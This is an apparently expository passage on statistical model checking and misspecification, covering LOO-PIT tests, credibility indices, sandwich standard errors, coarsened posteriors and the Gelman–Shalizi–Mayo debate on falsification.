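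The five values are not independent, though. The deviations still add up to zero, so the measurements can't all be higher than predicted. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, proved that this dependence weakens as the sample grows and strengthens as the model becomes more flexible. The dependence makes tests that assume independence reject too rarely. In the paper's simulations of a correct model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejected at most 0.2% of the time.

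One proposed method converts each PIT value to a p-value and combines the p-values in a way that tolerates dependence. In its simplest version, the p-value is twice the distance from the PIT value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so a PIT value of 0.0001 gives a p-value of 0.0002. The analyst then converts each p-value to a Cauchy variable and compares the average of these variables with the Cauchy distribution. The tails of that distribution are so heavy that a very large average nearly always comes from a few very large values, and correlation makes little difference. One PIT value of 0.0001 among 100 unremarkable ones gives a combined p-value of about 0.02.

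This test rejected correct models between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time, even when the model was very flexible. A second test sorts the PIT values and checks, for example, whether the tenth smallest of 100 is close to 0.1. It often rejected correct models too rarely, with rates as low as 0.4%.

The simplest test was much better than the others at detecting data with heavier tails than the model allows. If the data have lighter tails, few PIT values fall near 0 or 1, so none of the individual p-values is small, and Tesso and Vehtari found that the power of their tests fell to zero. When the model ignores the order of the data, leave-one-out values also can't reveal patterns in that order. For example, the 20 trials with their long runs would give the same set of values in any arrangement. For a time series, the analyst can instead predict each observation from only the earlier ones.

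### Checking against single posterior draws

Another remedy is to compute the PIT values from a single posterior draw of θ instead of averaging over many. In the example of five measurements, the draw scatters around the average of the measurements with a variance of 0.2σ², exactly the variance that fitting removed. The deviations from the drawn value have a variance of σ² and are independent of one another. More generally, if θ comes from the prior and the data from the model, a posterior draw has the same joint distribution with the data as the true θ.

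A check that uses a single posterior draw may give a different answer with another draw. The uniform parametrization checks that Covington and Miller introduced in 2025 test the values from many posterior draws and combine the p-values with the Cauchy method, without refitting the model. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations, versions with a nominal 5% error rate rejected correct models between 6% and 11% of the time. They usually had less power than the leave-one-out tests, although Tesso and Vehtari designed the rival method. They outperformed the simplest leave-one-out test when random noise mattered much more than uncertainty about the parameters, as in data modelled on a trial of a treatment for cannabis dependence. In those cases, even a single draw often did as well.

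### The methods side by side

| Method | Calibrated? | Refits needed | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior predictive check | Usually not; too cautious | None | Misfit in features that fitting does not reproduce |
| Double simulation | Yes, if the prior is taken literally | One per simulated data set | The same misfit, and conflict between data and prior |
| Largest gap between data and fitted curve | In large samples of independent values | A quick estimate per replication | Wrong shape of distribution |
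| Partial predictive p-value | In large samples | None, but a new derivation per test quantity | Misfit in the chosen quantity, unless it is sufficient |
| Holdout or single split check | In large samples | One, on part of the data | Overfitting and large misfits |
| Divided split check | In large samples with a weak prior | One per fold, on little data | Subtle misfits, given thousands of observations |
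| Leave-one-out PIT tests | Nearly; some are too cautious | Usually none | Heavy tails and skewness, but not light tails |
| Uniform parametrization checks | Roughly; they reject somewhat too often | None | Similar faults, usually with less power |

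## How wrong a model is, and what its estimates still mean

A calibrated check rejects a correct model at a known rate. But most models that analysts check are wrong, and how often a check rejects a wrong model depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data.

### Why enough data will reject any false model

Take a slightly loaded die on which six comes up 18% of the time and each other face 16.4%. The model is a fair die, which gives every face 16.7%. Pearson's chi-squared test adds up the misfit over the six faces:

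X² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

For a fair die the statistic averages 5, and it exceeds 11.07 in only 5% of experiments. For the loaded die it averages about

5 + n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ = 5 + 0.00128n

where n is the number of rolls, qᵢ is the true probability of face i and pᵢ is the model's. The 5 comes from chance and doesn't change with n. The other term comes from the loading and grows in proportion to n.

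| Rolls | Average chi-squared statistic | Chance that the test rejects a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 17.8 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 133 | Practically 100% |

The die is equally loaded in every row. Likewise, the Jarque–Bera test did not reject normality for mildly skewed residuals in a small sample but did in a larger one.

Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, quote Joseph Berkson's 1938 complaint about the chi-squared test. He wrote that a normal curve fitted to about 200,000 real measurements of any kind will give a tiny p-value. If the analyst already knows how the test would come out on a large sample, he argued, running it on a small one is no use, and "it is no test at all!"

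Berkson was right that a test on a huge sample is bound to reject the model, but a rejection in a small sample gives some information about the size of the error. With 1,000 rolls, the test has an 80% chance of rejecting only if the probability of a six is about 21%.

### Measuring misfit separately from sample size

Lindsay and Liu turned this observation into a measure, the model credibility index N*, which is the sample size at which a 5% test would reject the model half the time. The index is infinite if the model is exactly right. For the loaded die, N* is about 5,500 rolls, so an analyst with only a few hundred rolls could hardly tell the die from a fair one.

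To estimate N* from real data, the analyst draws many smaller samples from the full data set, tests each one, and finds the sample size at which half of them fail. Lindsay and Liu did this with the blood pressures of 1,239 women. A quantile plot was nearly straight except at the ends, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected normality with a p-value of 0.0016. Samples of 100 failed only 13% of the time, and N* was 315. For comparison, N* was about 485 for data from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal.

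The index N* can reverse the ranking that a test statistic gives. The chi-squared statistic for independence was 138 in a table of hair colour against eye colour for 592 people, and 569 in a table of number of children against income for 25,263 cases. Both are far beyond the critical value. N* was 32 for the first table and 425 for the second, so number of children and income were much closer to independent than hair and eye colour, despite the larger chi-squared statistic.

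N* depends on the choice of test. The blood pressures gave 315 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 240 with chi-squared and 220 with Shapiro–Wilk. Kolmogorov–Smirnov is more sensitive to the middle of a distribution than to its tails, so Lindsay and Liu advise using a different test to check the tails. It is also sensitive to rounding. It passed the heights of 2,603 women recorded to a tenth of a centimetre but rejected the same heights rounded to whole centimetres.

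The estimate is also quite uncertain when the full sample is no more than about ten times the size of the subsamples, as Lindsay and Liu warn. The sample of 1,239 blood pressures is only about four times as large as 315, so 315 is a rough figure for any wider population of women.

Lindsay had earlier helped to devise a measure that is easier to explain. Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994), in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods*, proposed it for tables of counts. It splits the population into a part that follows the model exactly and a part that can follow any distribution at all:

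true distribution = (1 − π) × model + π × anything

The mixture index of fit is the smallest fraction π of a population that must be set aside for the model to describe the rest exactly. If a loaded die lands on six 18% of the time and on each other face 16.4% of the time, its index under the fair-die model is 1.6%. The same frequencies would result if 98.4% of the rolls came from a fair die and the other 1.6% always landed on six.

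The index doesn't depend on sample size, but a simple estimate of it does. In 1,000 rolls of a fair die, the rarest face will typically come up about 15% of the time by chance, and the index calculated from those counts is about 10%. After 100,000 rolls it is still about 1%. The estimate therefore needs a correction for chance before anyone can use it to compare data sets of different sizes.

Rudas (1999), in *The mixture index of fit and minimax regression*, extended the index to continuous data, including regression. The index can be very harsh for such data. Every normal distribution gives some probability to negative heights, and nobody has a negative height. So, strictly speaking, no part of any population has normally distributed heights, and the index for a normal model of height is 100%.

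In 1954 Hodges and Lehmann suggested another approach, which keeps the test but changes the hypothesis to say that the truth lies within a tolerated distance of the model. Suppose an analyst will accept any die no further from fair than one whose six comes up 20% of the time. With 100,000 rolls, the critical value rises from 11.07 to about 900, and the loaded die, with a statistic of 133, passes easily.

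The analyst has to choose the tolerance, here 20%. According to Lindsay and Liu, Hodges and Lehmann did not discuss in detail how to choose it. Lindsay and Liu find distances hard to interpret and prefer N* for that reason. But no general rule could supply the figure, because a casino and a family playing a board game need different tolerances for the same die. Passing the test with few rolls is also weak evidence that the die is nearly fair. To show that it is, the analyst has to take as the null hypothesis that the die lies outside the tolerance, and reject it.

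### What a wrong model estimates

These measures describe how far a model is from the truth, but an analyst usually wants to know whether a particular estimate is any good. That depends on the value the estimate approaches as more data are collected.

The answer involves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) when the data come from q:

D(q, p) = E_q[ log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

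Here q is the true distribution and p is the model's. The divergence is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For the loaded die and the fair-die model it is 0.00063, so each roll adds that much, on average, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true probabilities. At that rate, the ratio is 1.9 after 1,000 rolls, 530 after 10,000 and about 10²⁷ after 100,000.

When a model has a parameter θ, the divergence D(θ) depends on θ. In a large sample, the average log likelihood is close to a constant minus D(θ), so the value of θ that maximizes the likelihood is close to the one that minimizes the divergence. Statisticians call the value that minimizes the divergence the pseudo-true value. If the model contains the true distribution, the smallest divergence is zero and the pseudo-true value is the true one.

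White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. But the limit may not be the quantity the analyst cares about, and the standard tests are no longer valid.

Bayesian estimates behave in much the same way. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gave conditions under which the posterior follows this pattern in large samples:

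p(θ | y) ≈ constant × p(θ) × exp(−n(D(θ) − D*))

D* is the smallest divergence that the prior allows. If a value of θ has a divergence 0.001 above D*, its posterior density falls by a factor of only 2.7 after 1,000 observations, but by a factor of 22,000 after 10,000. Earlier results of this kind, including those in Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), had mostly assumed independent observations. Shalizi allowed complicated dependence between observations and measured D as a rate per observation.

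One of Shalizi's examples is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. None of the candidate models is right, because each uses only a fixed number of past values. Once a run of ones is longer than that, those values don't determine whether its length so far is odd or even. Shalizi's conditions for convergence concern the prior and the data-generating process together, and he doubted that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee it.

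The posterior need not settle on a single value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an example in which it doesn't converge. This can happen when several values are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, with equal prior probabilities. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 50 heads would be unremarkable, yet it would put the odds on 60% at more than 600 million to one. Later, tails will lead by as many, and the odds on 40% will be just as high. The posterior keeps switching between the two values for ever, so high odds on one of them at any moment are not evidence that it is closer to the truth.

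### A normal model for exponential data

Gelman and Shalizi (2013) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the effect of misspecification on the parameters of scientific interest "can range from non-existent to profound". Both extremes can occur in the same model.

Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 minute, and an analyst fits a normal distribution. The divergence is smallest when the normal has the same mean and variance as the data, so the pseudo-true mean and standard deviation are both 1 minute. The smallest divergence is 0.42, nearly 700 times the loaded die's.

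| Quantity | True value | Fitted normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Standard error of the mean, 100 observations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of the variance, 100 observations | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.69 | 1 |
| Chance of a wait below zero | 0 | 16% |
| Chance of a wait above 2 minutes | 13.5% | 15.9% |
| Chance of a wait above 5 minutes | 0.67% | 0.0032% |

The model's mean and its standard error are right, as the earlier results on means suggest. Its estimate of the chance of waiting more than 5 minutes is about 200 times too low, at one customer in 32,000 when the true figure is one in 150. By any overall measure this model is much worse than the fair-die model, but someone who needs only the average wait can use it safely.

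More data will not correct the model's poor fit in the tail. A normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.62 would give the right chance of a wait above 5 minutes, but its divergence is 0.59, and after 100 observations the likelihood typically favours a standard deviation of 1 by a factor of about 30 million. The likelihood depends mostly on how well the model fits the bulk of the data, because waits above 5 minutes are too rare to have much effect.

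### Robust standard errors

The standard error of the variance in the table is half what it should be, so a 95% interval for the variance would cover the true value only about 67% of the time, however large the sample. Robust standard errors correct this problem by estimating the uncertainty from the data instead of deriving it from the model.

In a regression with one predictor, the usual formula for the variance of the slope is s² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². It assumes that every error has the same variance. The robust version uses each point's own squared residual:

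robust variance of the slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² eᵢ² / (Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²)²

A single squared residual is a poor estimate of the error variance at that point, but the sum averages many of them. With several predictors, the formula puts the residuals between two copies of the same matrix, so statisticians call it the sandwich estimator.

The correction can be large. Suppose the true relationship is exactly a straight line, x is normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the errors is proportional to the distance of x from its mean. The true standard error of the slope is then 1.7 times the usual one, and the usual 95% interval covers the slope about 74% of the time. The robust formula corrects this coverage, but collecting more data does not.

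Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, drew attention to White's less familiar result that the sandwich estimator also works when the true relationship is a curve. (This is Richard Berk, not the Berk of the 1966 paper.) They interpret the slope as that of the straight line closest to the curve over the whole population. For the earlier curve y = x², the slope is 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, so it depends on which values of x the population contains.

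The curve also makes the fitted slope more uncertain. If an analyst draws 100 values of x at random between 0 and 1 and computes y = x² without any error, the slope of the fitted line still varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of about 0.032. The usual formula, which treats the values of x as fixed, gives 0.026. If they were fixed, the slope would not vary at all.

Buja and colleagues illustrated the differences with a regression on homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. These are three of its six predictors:

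| Predictor | Slope | Usual standard error | Robust standard error | Slope divided by usual error | Slope divided by robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage vacant | 4.63 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Percentage industrial | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Median income ($1,000) | −0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

The effect of industrial share looks clearly significant with the usual standard error and unconvincing with the robust, or "sandwich", one. For income, the robust error is smaller than the usual one, so robust errors are not always larger. Resampling whole census tracts gave almost the same errors as the sandwich formula, which is good evidence that the formula works here. Buja and colleagues note that the sandwich estimator can be less precise than the usual one when the model is right, and that it is very sensitive to outliers.

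David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, raised a more basic objection in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009). If the model is nearly correct, he argued, the usual standard errors are too, and robust ones are unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the robust standard errors may measure the uncertainty correctly, but the parameters are "likely to be meaningless–except perhaps as descriptive statistics". Robust standard errors also don't account for bias, which may be large.

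The exponential example supports his point. An analyst could attach a robust standard error to the normal model's estimate of the chance of a wait above 5 minutes. As the sample grew, the standard error would shrink towards zero and the estimate would approach 0.0032%, far below the true figure of 0.67%.

Freedman's dilemma leaves out some cases. In the regression where only the error variance was wrong, the slope meant what the analyst thought it meant, but the usual standard error was badly off. Freedman was also writing mainly about yes-or-no outcomes. A least-squares slope is easier to defend as a description, because it is an average of the slopes between all pairs of points, with more weight on pairs that are far apart in x.

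Buja, Berk and colleagues accept the descriptive reading, and in *Models as Approximations II* (2016) they extended it to other kinds of regression by redefining parameters as summaries of whatever distribution the data have. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends that analysts always treat a model as a best approximation. More data improves the estimate of that approximation but does not close the gap between the approximation and the truth. Freedman would have asked why anyone wants the approximation. For y = x², the answer depends on the use. The line is a fair summary of the trend between 0 and 1 but predicts y poorly at 2.

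### Coarsened posteriors

Robust standard errors are mostly a frequentist remedy. Miller and Dunson (2015) proposed a Bayesian one in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*. They treat the real data as a slightly corrupted copy of ideal data that follow the model exactly. An ordinary posterior conditions on the two being identical. Theirs conditions only on the divergence between them being below a small threshold, which has its own prior with mean 1/α.

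In practice the analyst raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1:

coarsened posterior ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)^ζ, where ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

This approximation in effect replaces the sample size n with nζ. When n is much smaller than α, nζ is close to n and hardly anything changes. As n grows, nζ approaches α but never exceeds it. With α = 1,250, a million observations count as slightly fewer than 1,250.

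Miller and Dunson's simplest example compares the hypothesis that a success rate is exactly 50% with a uniform prior on all other rates, giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. They suppose that faults in the experiment could shift the observed rate by about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Their formulas give these probabilities for the 50% hypothesis:

| Trials | 51% succeed, ordinary posterior | 51% succeed, coarsened | 56% succeed, coarsened |
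|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 2 million | 96% | 0.4% |

With enough data, the ordinary posterior rejects the hypothesis because of a shift of one percentage point, as the chi-squared test did with the die. The coarsened posterior tolerates that shift at any sample size but still rejects the hypothesis when the shift is six points.

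Coarsening is most useful for choosing between simple and complex models, because the ordinary posterior tends to favor a more complex model over a wrong simple one as the data grow. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of groups. With more data, the ordinary posterior used more and more groups to fit the skewness, while the coarsened posterior converged on two. In another simulation, each value depended on the previous four, with a small regular wave added to the noise. At 10,000 observations, the coarsened posterior put most of its probability on a dependence on four previous values for any α between about 100 and 1,200.

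α is hard to choose because it requires some idea of how wrong the model is. In a simulated regression with a slight curve, Miller and Dunson chose α = 50 by "cheating", as they put it, and using their knowledge of the truth. All the coarsened 95% intervals contained the true coefficients, while several of the ordinary ones were far off. But α = 50 makes 10,000 observations count as 50, so the intervals are roughly 14 times as wide as they would otherwise be. Miller and Dunson admit that the posterior for the coefficient that mattered most was much wider than necessary.

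Miller and Dunson acknowledge the influence of the credibility index. Their α is roughly a sample size at which the analyst is willing to overlook the difference between the model and the data. N* could suggest a value for α, although that value would depend on a particular test and come from the same data.

Coarsening widens the posterior without moving its centre much, unless the prior is strong. A coarsened normal model for the waiting times would still centre on a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and would still predict far too few long waits. Among 100,000 waits, about 670 would last more than 5 minutes, but the ordinary fitted model predicts only three. Miller and Dunson themselves say that when the analyst can easily model the cause of the misfit, it is most sensible to include it in the model.

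## What a failed check refutes

A failed check seldom identifies the cause of the misfit, which an analyst has to find before building it into the model. Philosophers of science discussed the same difficulty with scientific theories long before statisticians began simulating replicated data.

### From impossible to improbable

If a theory implies that something cannot happen, and it happens, the theory is false. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his account of science on this rule. He argued that no number of observations can prove a general law but a single counterexample refutes it, so scientists should make predictions that could fail and then test them. He was inspired by Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's even though Newton's had succeeded for centuries.

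A statistical model rarely rules out any outcome. In the earlier example, 20 trials with only 3 switches are possible but rare under the binomial model. Gelman and Shalizi therefore consider Popper's rule inadequate for statistical hypotheses and find it odd that he ignored the theory of significance tests.

A result refutes a model if it is impossible under the model, but not just because it is very unlikely. Every particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so if low probability were enough, any sequence would count against the coin being fair. A p-value avoids this problem because it is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is true.

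The p-value is still not the probability that the model is true, and the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) uses the example of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She is right about five cups out of five, which someone guessing would manage 3% of the time. Suppose that people with the ability are right three times in four, and that one claimant in three has it. After five correct answers, the probability that she is guessing is 21%. If only one claimant in a hundred has the ability, it is 93%.

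The statistician R. A. Fisher did not accept a single small p-value as proof of an effect. In *Gelman at the PSA*, her comments on a talk Gelman gave in 2016, Mayo cites Fisher's requirement that repeating a study should rarely fail to give a significant result. One of her examples is hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that it helps prevent heart disease, but in 2002 large randomized trials found that it increased the risk.

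Popper also wanted evidence of a reproducible effect before counting a theory as refuted. Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, points out that concluding that an effect is reproducible goes beyond the data already collected. Statistical falsification is therefore partly inductive, although Gelman and Shalizi describe their method as deductive.

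### Which assumption to blame

A reproducible misfit still counts only against a whole package of assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory makes predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments. If a theory H and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a result that does not occur, all that follows is

not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ)

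so at least one of them is false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine added that scientists can always blame an auxiliary assumption and keep the theory.

In a Bayesian analysis, the assumptions being tested together include the prior, the likelihood and the accuracy of the records. Besides the explanations already mentioned, the 3 switches may have occurred because somebody sorted part of the data before entering it.

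Checks that rely on different assumptions can narrow down which assumption failed. The version of the switches check that fixed the number of ones at 7 did not use the prior, and its p-value was still 0.002, so the prior cannot be the cause. *Checking for model failure and for prior-data conflict* separates faults in the likelihood from conflict between the prior and the data. Mayo recommends checking the likelihood first.

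In *Tour IV More Auditing* (2018), a chapter of her book on severe testing, Mayo describes a regression by Spanos that shows how easily an analyst can blame the wrong assumption. The regression predicted the US population in each year from 1955 to 1989 from an unrelated quantity that also grew over time, and it explained 99.5% of the variance. If the residuals were pure noise, they would form about 23 runs of consecutive rises or falls, but they formed 18, which is about two standard errors too few (p ≈ 0.02). The test assumes that the errors are independent and identically distributed, so it does not show which assumption fails.

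The Durbin–Watson test also rejected the model. The test assumes that the rest of the model is correct, so it could not have identified a different fault. Even so, many analysts would respond to the rejection by adding a term that links each error to the one before. The obvious fault was that both series rose steadily, whereas the regression assumes that their averages stay constant. Spanos added time as a predictor to deal with this. With the trend removed, plots of both series also showed cycles, a sign of dependence that the trend had obscured.

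### Whether the check could have caught the error

A check that passes has its own ambiguity. By Mayo's standard of severity, passing counts for little if a false model would probably have passed too. Suppose that the chance of success is known to be one half, and that the analyst rejects independence if 20 trials contain 5 or fewer switches:

| Correlation between neighbouring trials | Chance of 5 or fewer switches |
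|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 84% |

Passing the check is fairly good evidence against a correlation of 0.6 but weak evidence against one of 0.3. Severity also depends on the actual result, so 9 switches are stronger evidence against dependence than 6, although both pass.

Similarly, too few switches are good evidence that something is wrong, but poor evidence for any one cause, because the other causes would also lead to too few switches.

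Gelman and Shalizi accept that a high p-value supports a model only if a false model would probably have produced a lower one. Mayo replied that they had not explained how to determine whether this condition holds. Gelman (2011) wrote in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis* that power was not a big concern for him, because a check without power covers a feature that the model fits automatically. His position is consistent with the severity requirement only if the analyst does not count passing such a check as support for the model.

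### Why checking has to come from outside the model

Gelman recalls going from poster to poster at a 1991 Bayesian conference in Valencia and hearing that checking model fit was illegitimate. The presenters thought a Bayesian model expressed somebody's beliefs, so there was nothing to test. In the philosophy that Gelman and Shalizi call the "usual story", scientists learn by updating the probabilities of candidate models.

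Gelman and Shalizi object by imagining an agent that learns only by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed list of models. A model that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, and the probabilities of the listed models always add to 1. The agent can therefore shift its belief from one model to another but can never conclude that all of them are bad. The statistician knows that the list is incomplete and so has to check the agent's work.

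Box gave an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks almost certain, but a fourth model that nobody has thought of may be a thousand times more probable. Including it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.1%. Adding "none of the above" to the list does not help, because applying Bayes' rule would require the probability of the data under models that nobody has specified.

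The statistician Mark Schervish defended the usual story in a 1995 textbook. He argued that if the list contains every distribution an analyst is willing to consider, rejecting the whole list would mean rejecting probability models altogether, and that an analyst who is willing to consider others should add them. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every distribution that might be correct. Schervish's advice is sound once the analyst has thought of another model, but a failed check can be the reason to look for one.

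A check can show that a model is wrong without a rival model to compare it with. By the early twentieth century, anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury had shown physicists that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not exist yet. The blog post *Kind of Bayesian* uses Mercury to make the same point, and concedes that model comparison can never simply reject a model. Researchers could also tell that certain models of social networks were wrong before they had better ones. Simulations from the fitted models produced two kinds of network, neither of which looked like the real one, although the simulations matched it on average.

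Gelman and Shalizi want a check to show how a model fails. Gelman's example is a regression that predicted elections to the US Congress. Its predictions were wrong by more than 20% of the vote in 2.6% of the elections without an incumbent and 0.8% of those with one. The fitted model implied only 0.4%. The check showed that large errors were too common, especially where no incumbent was standing, but it did not explain them. In *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics, and (b) the self-correcting* (2024), Gelman says it is good that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they reveal a faulty model.

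### Two conclusions that changed after a plot

Gelman and Shalizi support their argument with two studies. The first concerned income and voting in US presidential elections. The model for a voter in state s was

Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx)

where logit⁻¹(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and x is family income in five steps from −2 to 2. Each state had its own intercept aₛ, which allowed Utah to be more Republican than California. But every state shared the slope b, so the odds of voting Republican were e⁴ᵇ times as high for the richest group as for the poorest in every state.

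The researchers plotted the average survey response at each income level in each state, and the model's fitted curves did not match these averages. They then gave each state its own slope for income and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not calculate the probability that either model was true.

The second study, by Gelman and the political scientist Gary King, asked how redrawing electoral districts affects state legislatures. The outcome was partisan bias, which was positive if the Democrats had more seats than the Republicans would have won with a similar share of the vote. The usual model for such data is

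bias after = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before) + β₂ × (1 if redrawn, 0 if not)

The model gives two parallel lines, and the distance between them, β₂, is the effect of redistricting. When the researchers plotted the data, the line for states that had not redrawn their districts was much steeper than the other. They then let the slopes differ and found that the main effect of redistricting was to move bias towards zero, whichever party had benefited before.

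The parallel lines could have hidden this effect completely. Suppose the slope is 0.8 without redistricting and 0.3 with it, and both lines pass through zero. A state with a bias of 0.05 would then move to 0.04 if it kept its districts and 0.015 if it redrew them. A state with a bias of −0.05 would move to −0.04 or −0.015. Compared with keeping the districts, redrawing them changes the resulting bias by −0.025 in the first state and +0.025 in the second, so the average effect, which is all β₂ can describe, is zero.

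These studies are good evidence that a plot can reveal a misfit nobody was looking for and that fixing it can change the conclusion. They do not show that the Bayesian method was necessary. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) conceded to the statistician Stephen Senn that other methods could have achieved similar results.

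### Whether to fit a larger model instead

The psychologist John Kruschke agreed that analysts should look for misfit but thought they should skip the p-value. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), he simulated 50 points from a gentle curve with a few very large errors and fitted a straight line with normal errors. To measure the curvature, he added the residuals of the two outermost points and subtracted those of the two middle ones. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight line.

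He then fitted a larger model with an x² term and heavy-tailed errors. The coefficient of x² was about 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is strong evidence that the relationship was curved.

Next he searched the residuals of this larger model for anything odd. He noticed a slight twist and devised a test quantity to match it, comparing 2 points just above the middle with 12 below it. The p-value was 0.032, even though this model had generated the data.

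The first example mostly shows that the test quantity was poor. It used only 4 of the 50 points, and the large errors had inflated the normal model's spread. The second example is a stronger objection and supports Bruce Hill's warning about analysts who are free to choose any test quantity. But an analyst can also choose the larger model after seeing the data, as Kruschke did when he noticed the curve. Kruschke replied that a sceptical prior and the extra uncertainty from additional parameters penalize arbitrary terms. That gives some protection, but the larger model may still be bad, so the analyst has to check it too.

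Kruschke also suggested that looking at a plot may be Bayesian, if the brain uses prior knowledge to identify the pattern. Gelman and Shalizi were interested but wondered how a computer program could judge the discrepancies without a person's help. The neural network that reads residual plots is a partial answer, but it was trained on simulated faults that people had chosen.

### Posterior probabilities for models

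Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agreed that analysts must check and revise their models but kept Bayes' rule as the central method for weighing hypotheses. They objected to Gelman and Shalizi's treatment of the prior as a device for stabilizing estimates. They argued that if the prior is not a real probability distribution, it is unclear what the posterior means or what data simulated from it can test. Gelman and Shalizi partly conceded this in their reply, since an analyst who does not commit to an assumption loses a chance to refute it.

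They did not accept posterior probabilities for models, because these can depend heavily on arbitrary choices. Suppose two models have equal posterior probabilities, and one has an extra parameter whose prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100. The data give a precise estimate of the parameter, near zero. If the analyst changes the standard deviation to 1,000, the estimate hardly moves, but the prior density near zero falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. The probability of the data under that model falls by about the same factor, so the model's posterior probability drops from 50% to about 9%.

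Gelman and Shalizi would rather build one model that includes both competing models. Political scientists had compared two theories of voting in Norway and Sweden. In one, people prefer the party closest to their own views. In the other, they prefer parties on their side of an issue, especially those further from the centre. A combined model lets voters do some of each, and researchers can estimate how much of each from the data.

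A reader of Gelman's blog defended posterior probabilities differently, arguing that anyone who rejects a model after a check must informally have given it a low probability, believing that a much better model would be easy to find. On this view, checking is a quick approximation to Bayesian reasoning. Gelman replied, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, that this might be a fruitful way to see it, but that he was not assigning any such probabilities. The reader is right that choosing a test quantity involves some idea of what could be wrong. But applying Bayes' rule requires every alternative to be fully specified, and when a check fails the analyst often has only a vague idea of what the alternatives are.

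Gelman had already admitted a weakness in his position. He uses Bayes' rule for a model's parameters but not for choosing among separate models, and he could not say exactly when a parameter becomes a list of models. Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from five measurements, and the prior and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 10. Restricting the mean to whole numbers barely changes the conclusions, but each whole number could then count as a separate model. Gelman also accepted that his framework does not cover how to change a model after a check.

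### Revising a model on the same data

Mayo thought the researchers in the voting study needed more justification for choosing separate slopes. The plots showed that a common slope did not fit, but she asked how they had ruled out other sources of misfit. In *Gelman's response to my comment on Jaynes* (2013), she argued that fitting the same data better is not enough to support a new model, because many other models might also have fixed the misfit. Gelman and Shalizi replied that they had no firm rule for when a discrepancy is significant or what to do about it, and that they were still struggling with this in their applied work. After the 2008 election, they found that even the model with separate slopes did not fit, especially when they tried to include ethnic groups.

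A revised model will usually pass the check that prompted the revision. In the voting study, for example, each state's new slope follows that state's data.

Revision also distorts the estimates. Suppose an analyst adds a term to a regression only if its estimate is significant at the 5% level, and then reports the usual 95% interval. The results depend on the term's true size, measured here in standard errors:

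| True size | Chance that the analyst adds the term | Average size of the estimate when added | Reported intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 97% |

A term with a true size of 1 looks two and a half times as large as it is, and its reported p-value is always below 0.05. This happens because the analyst uses the same data to choose the term and to measure it. An analyst who always included the term would have accurate intervals in every row.

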